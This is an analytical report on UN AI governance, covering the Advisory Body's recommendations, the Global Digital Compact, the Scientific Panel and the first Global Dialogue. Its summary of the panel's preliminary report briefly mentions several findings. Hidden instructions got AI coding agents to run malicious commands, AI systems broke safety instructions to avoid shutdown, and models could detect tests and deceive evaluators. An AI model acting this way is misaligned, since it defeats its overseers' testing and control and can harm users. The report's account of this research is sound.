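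*Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, published by Tech Policy Press, asked whether the UN should build new institutions, rely on existing ones or just be "a kind of global scold". The four claims make a reasonable case for a meeting place and a shared source of information, but a much weaker one for giving the UN authority over AI companies, which the Advisory Body's members did not ask for in the end.

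### The seven recommendations

The interim report listed tasks for an international system without saying which institutions should carry them out. The tasks ranged from scientific assessment, which the members thought could start within a year, to enforcement and emergency "off-switches", which might take three years. The final report proposed seven specific arrangements, all at the milder end of that range.

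1. A scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on useful applications, and extra reports when new risks emerged.
2. A policy dialogue would take place twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. Governments would compare their rules and could voluntarily report serious AI incidents.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards and identify gaps. ITU and the other standards bodies would go on writing the standards themselves.
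4. A capacity development network would link training centres, ideally one or two in each region, and give researchers in poorer countries access to trainers, data and computing time.
5. A global fund would collect money and donated services to pay for such access.
6. A data framework would provide common definitions and model contracts for sharing training data. It would not create new legal rights.
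7. An AI office in the Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General, partly with staff on loan from UN agencies.

The Advisory Body's members modelled their proposed AI panel partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. In its response to the interim report, the US government objected that the IPCC could build on existing evidence and agreement, whereas AI researchers disagree even about what counts as good evidence. It argued that an AI panel would therefore report "the particular intuitions of the selected experts". In the final report, the members said that no existing panel was a perfect fit and asked for a survey of where scientists agree and where more research is needed. Such a survey would partly address the objection, since an accurate description of a disagreement can be useful, but it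 would still matter a great deal who chose the experts.

The Advisory Body estimated that the fund would need between $350 million and $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. The fund would pay for things like shared computers for training smaller models, perhaps including one that could teach farmers in their own language, and for data sets that no company has a commercial reason to compile. The Advisory Body did not promise poor countries the most powerful computers. Governments, companies, charities, civil society and UN agencies would have seats on the fund's board.

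The members had some evidence that the fund was needed. In a second survey, of about 120 experts in August 2024, 46 per cent thought AI was likely to bring major progress on the UN's development goals in richer countries within three years, but only 21 per cent thought so for poorer ones. The members also pointed out that the fund would cost less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. The UN's record of raising such money is less encouraging. Its Joint SDG Fund, which supports the same goals, received $57.7 million from around 16 donors in 2023, about a sixth of the lower estimate for the AI fund. Companies had given the Joint SDG Fund $83,155 since 2017.

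### Why the members did not propose an AI agency

The Advisory Body's terms of reference invited it to make detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI, but the members decided against proposing one for the time being. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. Some feedback on the interim report had also been that states would have to agree on treaty obligations before anyone could enforce them.

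The Advisory Body considered the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not making weapons with it. IAEA inspectors look for specific materials, such as enriched uranium, that have no equivalent in AI. Governments control much of the nuclear equipment, while companies hold many of the strongest AI systems. The members also thought that AI weapons would be cheaper to build and easier to hide than nuclear ones. This is convincing for weapons that use ordinary AI models, but less so for training the most advanced models, which requires very large and expensive data centres.

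They were more positive about looser arrangements. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that fights money laundering, operates without a treaty. Its members review one another's laws, and countries that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. International aviation standards work because an airline that fails to meet them can lose access to foreign markets. Either method would still need governments to agree on the AI rules.

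The Advisory Body named three developments that could justify a formal process towards an agency:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the use of systems that investigators cannot trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, which the members did not see in the systems of 2024

An agency could then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and check that states kept their promises.

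Some organisations that commented on the interim report wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth", while the US government considered even a panel or a fund premature. Global Partners Digital, which had supported the members' work throughout the year, wrote in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that it had welcomed the Advisory Body as an opening for the UN to lead on coordination, which does not require inspectors.

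Timing is the weak point for anyone who worries mainly about losing control of AI. The members warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear, and in the interim report they had estimated that enforcement would take about 36 months to set up. They gave no one responsibility for announcing that the world had crossed a threshold, and they left it to member states to decide whether to open talks. As a safeguard, they proposed that the scientific panel commission research on the question and keep watch.

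The first threshold is also easy to dispute, because it requires only the "prospect" of uncontrollable systems. A footnote in the final report cites a 2023 statement in which AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who agrees with that statement could argue that the world had crossed the threshold before the members wrote it, although the statement did not call for an agency. AI has also advanced since the report. Some experts in the 2024 survey expected AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to be among the surprises of 2025, and such agents are now in common use.

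The Advisory Body was probably right that governments would not accept an agency in 2024, given how they treated its more modest proposals. But its decision not to propose one does little to address the safety concern, since it offered no plan for building an agency quickly if one became necessary.

The Advisory Body was firmer about weapons. It wanted states to ban AI from selecting and attacking targets on its own, and it urged them to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. It did not include this among its seven recommendations, and the Compact could not take it up because the Compact covers only non-military uses of AI.

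### How much of the report reached the Compact

The Advisory Body released its final report on 19 September 2024, three days before states adopted the Compact. The report cannot be the main source of the Compact's AI clauses, because the zero draft in April already included a scientific panel, a yearly dialogue and an office in the Secretariat, as CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* noted. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* reported that a later draft turned the dialogue into an "International Contact Group". It later became a dialogue again.

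The interim report is a more likely influence. In it, the members suggested an expert process similar to the IPCC that would report "every six months", and the zero draft gave its panel the same unusual timetable. They also proposed regular meetings to compare policies, though not a yearly dialogue by name. The ideas could also have spread through the Envoy's office, which served the Advisory Body and held consultations on the Compact. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) claims that the recommendations "provided inspiration" for states adopting the Compact. That is fair for the fund, since states mentioned the Advisory Body's proposal in the text, but it overstates the influence of the final report as a whole.

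| Recommendation | What states did in the Compact | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted it, with no timetable | The Scientific Panel has 40 experts and reports every year |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Adopted it, with no timetable | The Global Dialogue meets once a year |
| Standards exchange | Called on standards bodies to cooperate instead | ITU and other standards bodies still write the standards |
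| Capacity development network | Made a general promise to help build capacity | UN agencies such as ITU and UNESCO run their own programmes |
| Global fund | Asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options | Any fund depends on voluntary donors |
| Data framework | Set up a working group on data governance in general | The group is due to report by September 2027 |
| AI office | Asked for an office covering all digital technology | ODET has six regular posts and a remit much wider than AI |

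States were readiest to accept the proposals for study and discussion, which cost little and commit them to nothing. The proposed AI office also went ahead, though not as one devoted to AI. The members' plan for supporting the panel changed less. They had proposed a team drawn from the AI office and agencies such as ITU and UNESCO. In 2025, the first draft of the resolution on the panel and the dialogue likewise called on ODET, ITU and UNESCO, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

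Developing countries lost most from the changes. States agreed to "help to build capacities, especially in developing countries" (quoted in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*), but they did not say who would pay. The Advisory Body published its estimate of at least $350 million a year too late to help, after negotiators had already removed a $100 million target from the Compact.

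## The Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the two AI bodies that states had promised in the Compact. The Scientific Panel's experts review research on AI, and the Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting to discuss policy.

Suppose researchers find that safety tests often miss deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The Scientific Panel can report the finding and explain how strong the evidence is, but it may not tell governments to pass a law on testing. Ministers at the Global Dialogue can compare their testing laws, but their conclusions are not binding.

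### The terms of resolution 79/325

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the rules for both bodies. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts, and the Assembly appoints them to the Scientific Panel for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not serve.

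The experts must give the Assembly one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also write shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue, and their co-chairs hear governments' views in the Assembly up to twice a year.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. States did not specify which interests would disqualify a candidate or who would judge the disclosures. Someone who works for an AI company can therefore disclose the job and still serve.

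States also provided no new money. They asked the Secretary-General to find a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates" by drawing on the whole UN system, including the working group that ITU and UNESCO support. Donors may help if their contributions are public. Both bodies must limit their work to non-military uses of AI.

The Global Dialogue lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its seven topics include safe AI systems, human rights and open-source software. Two co-chairs, again one from each group of countries, write a summary afterwards. States do not negotiate the summary, so it records the co-chairs' impression of the meeting.

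### What states changed in the drafts

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which began in January 2025. The most contested question was how close governments should be to the experts. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes revision 1, in which the two countries proposed a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the General Assembly where governments would have met twice a year to discuss the experts' work and give them input. The Plenary would also have elected half of the 20-member committee that appointed the experts, and the Secretary-General would have picked the other half.

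The proposal lasted about three weeks and no longer appeared in revision 2 on 4 June. The text changed again in revision 3 on 24 June and revision 4 on 17 July.

| | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States' own nominations | "Due consideration" | "Due consideration" | Not mentioned | "Due consideration" |
| Limit on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
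| Disclosing conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Political text on AI governance | A chapter in the Compact's review | A separate Assembly resolution | A negotiated declaration | "Common understandings" |

*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026) gives an inside account of the dispute. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, negotiated for the Group of 77 and China before he joined the council, an American think tank. He recalls that developing countries wanted a bigger say in nominations and a light link through which governments could give administrative guidance. Governments from the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for political influence.

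The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which a council of 40 states would work alongside a committee of experts, but states did not adopt it. The northern governments got what they wanted on the Plenary, and the developing countries got the clause on nominations restored at the very end.

The last row of the table matters most for 2027. The idea of an Assembly resolution on AI governance, which would have been a formal decision by member states, "proved to be a contentious point", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). A declaration would at least have been a recognisable kind of document, whereas "common understandings" have no settled form, which probably made them easier to accept.

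### Independence without a plenary

A scientific body that advises governments must be free to publish findings they dislike, but it also needs them to pay attention. Oweke compares the Scientific Panel with the IPCC, whose scientists have worked with this tension for decades. Governments help set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, while the scientists are responsible for assessing the evidence. A plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on preparing and approving reports.

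An IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. AI changes too quickly for a cycle that long. The Scientific Panel's members cite an estimate that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, it would double about ten times in a six-year cycle.

Yearly reports without government approval are therefore a sensible choice, but they have drawbacks. Governments find it awkward to disown a climate summary they have approved line by line, but they don't have to defend an AI report they had no part in writing. A yearly schedule also leaves the experts less time for outside review, and Oweke notes that their thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly report.

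The absence of a plenary also meant that nobody was clearly responsible for writing the Scientific Panel's rules of procedure. Oweke blames political expediency, saying governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a "vague" resolution. He is not neutral on this, because his former bloc wanted a closer link with governments. But he has a point about conflicts of interest, since a plenary could have settled those rules once, at the start, without delaying any report.

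The rules matter because four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies, by Oweke's count. Governments broadly agreed that the experts should be independent of such companies, but industry pays for much of the world's AI research, so excluding everyone with company ties would exclude a lot of expertise. Four people can't dictate a text that 40 have to agree on, but they might soften a passage about their employers, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

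Governments also wanted the UN itself to provide only administrative and logistical help, and they were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to ODET. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for shrinking donations and lobbying governments for stronger mandates. ODET did get a share in the Global Dialogue. At the opening ceremony, the announcer in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* introduced Gill and the heads of ITU and UNESCO as the heads of its joint secretariat.

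### The vote of February 2026

The open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). Guterres's list of 40 reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Paraguay and the United States voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

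The American representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay replied for the Group of 77 and China. Its representative recalled the bloc's demand for a fair part in shaping AI governance, said that well-governed AI could improve public services, education and health, and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

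The American charge is weak as a description of the resolution, because neither body can regulate anything. It is more plausible as a worry about where the process might lead, since an earlier draft provided for an Assembly resolution on AI governance. But the United States had let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote six months earlier. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that the United States did force a vote at that meeting on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

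Despite American opposition, two of the experts are from the United States, the most that the rules allow for any country. China and Germany also have two each.

Ukraine supported the Scientific Panel but objected to one member. Its representative expressed "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. He alleged that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and saw a potential conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose one name without withholding its support from the other 39.

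Britain's representative welcomed the appointments and asked the experts to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and then to publish them. These procedures would fill part of the gap that states had left in the resolution.

### The preliminary report

The experts first met on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after about three months' work. Their co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) divided its findings into seven domains:

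1. AI science and its likely course. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.
2. Uses in science, health, education and agriculture. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in maths practice by 48 per cent, but students who had relied on it did worse in a later test. A tutoring system that gave guided hints reduced this harm.
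3. The economy. Employment fell by roughly 15 per cent, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish researchers found almost no effect on jobs or wages.
4. Security, systems and the environment. By hiding instructions in material that AI coding agents read, attackers got them to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.
5. Human rights, information and democracy. Extra training made language models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and their false claims persuaded people as well as true ones did.
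6. Culture, personal autonomy and child safety. Translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.
7. Management, governance and reliability. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to company codes, but people rarely measure whether they work.

The experts warn that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". AI could help novices carry out cyberattacks, fraud or biological attacks. People could also lose control of AI agents, and the experts see "no scientific guarantees" that these agents will obey. In laboratory tests, AI systems have already broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

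Safety testing may not catch the problem, because leading models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that can also deceive could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Nobody has a reliable way to detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. The experts add that AI reportedly writes 75 per cent of developers' new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress and make control even harder. They also warn that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". They do not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

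The experts are fairly open about where the evidence is weak. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but the experts could not say how much this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. They also could not say whether productivity gains on single tasks will lead to economy-wide growth, or what will happen to jobs overall. Most economic studies cover rich countries and formal work, so the results may not hold where most of the world's workers live. Evidence on whether governance instruments work is also limited.

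The resulting problem, which the experts call an "evidence dilemma", is that governments can act now on incomplete evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. The experts cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the idea. Bengio is also that report's lead author, so the two reports are not fully independent confirmation of each other.

The report shows signs of haste. According to the executive summary, over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the chapter on the economy the starting year is 1940 and the figure applies only to the United States. The experts also come close to prescribing policy in places. They write that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and they suggest a UN platform as "one promising option" for regular talks with developers. These recommendations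 are mild, but a government that already suspects overreach will notice them.

Like the Advisory Body, the panel includes company employees but still criticized the industry. Its experts complain that developers largely design their own safety tests and choose most of the test data that government specialists see, so the public has to rely on "developer goodwill".

### The first Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew and colleagues, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives over 3,000 participants from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers. Perhaps the higher count includes people who registered but did not attend.

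The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that they observed:

- AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it well.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries benefit, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
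- Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protect children in particular.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring people together.

Few if any delegations would openly oppose any of these four. None of them mentions losing control of AI, although the experts had warned about it in the report they presented at the same meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) also quotes the co-chairs as recording that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

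Ayalew and colleagues read the delegations' statements and found less agreement on human rights than the co-chairs' third point suggests. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom.

Leaving human rights out of one statement does not prove opposition, and every state had accepted the topic when the Assembly adopted the resolution. A statement on behalf of the 134 countries in the Group of 77 and China tends to omit whatever some of them dislike. The split also isn't simply between rich and poor countries, since Japan is rich and Uruguay had spoken for the Group in February.

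The same paper identifies access to AI technology, together with the ability to set conditions on it, as a more promising theme. Many delegations raised it, it fits the UN's work on development, and the paper suggests it could produce real commitments. Acting on it would also be expensive, and states have so far offered only voluntary funding.

Governments can also take their proposals elsewhere. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* observes that the UN forum is advancing while China hopes to build alternative institutions for AI governance. China also supports the UN bodies, and in February it urged the experts to make capacity-building a "core issue". Because the United States opposes both bodies and China hopes to build an alternative, the two countries that develop almost all the leading AI models have little reason to treat the Global Dialogue as their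 main forum.

### "Common understandings" by September 2027

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Scientific Panel is due to present its next annual report at the Dialogue and has already begun to publish thematic briefs.

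The new co-chairs have a harder job than the first pair, who could record disagreements and leave them unresolved. Under the resolution, the new pair must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. They must consider the Global Dialogue summaries and contributions from companies, academics and civil society, but the agreement will be among governments only. The result will feed into the Compact's review in September 2027.

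Governments are most likely to agree on access to AI and help for poorer countries. Agreement on human rights will be harder, at least on anything more specific than the first summary. The co-chairs can use the experts' findings on loss of control, but they will need governments to raise the subject, which barely features in the first meeting's points of agreement.

States may also use the September review to decide whether the two bodies continue on their present terms. That decision could come well before the current experts finish their three-year appointments in February 2029.
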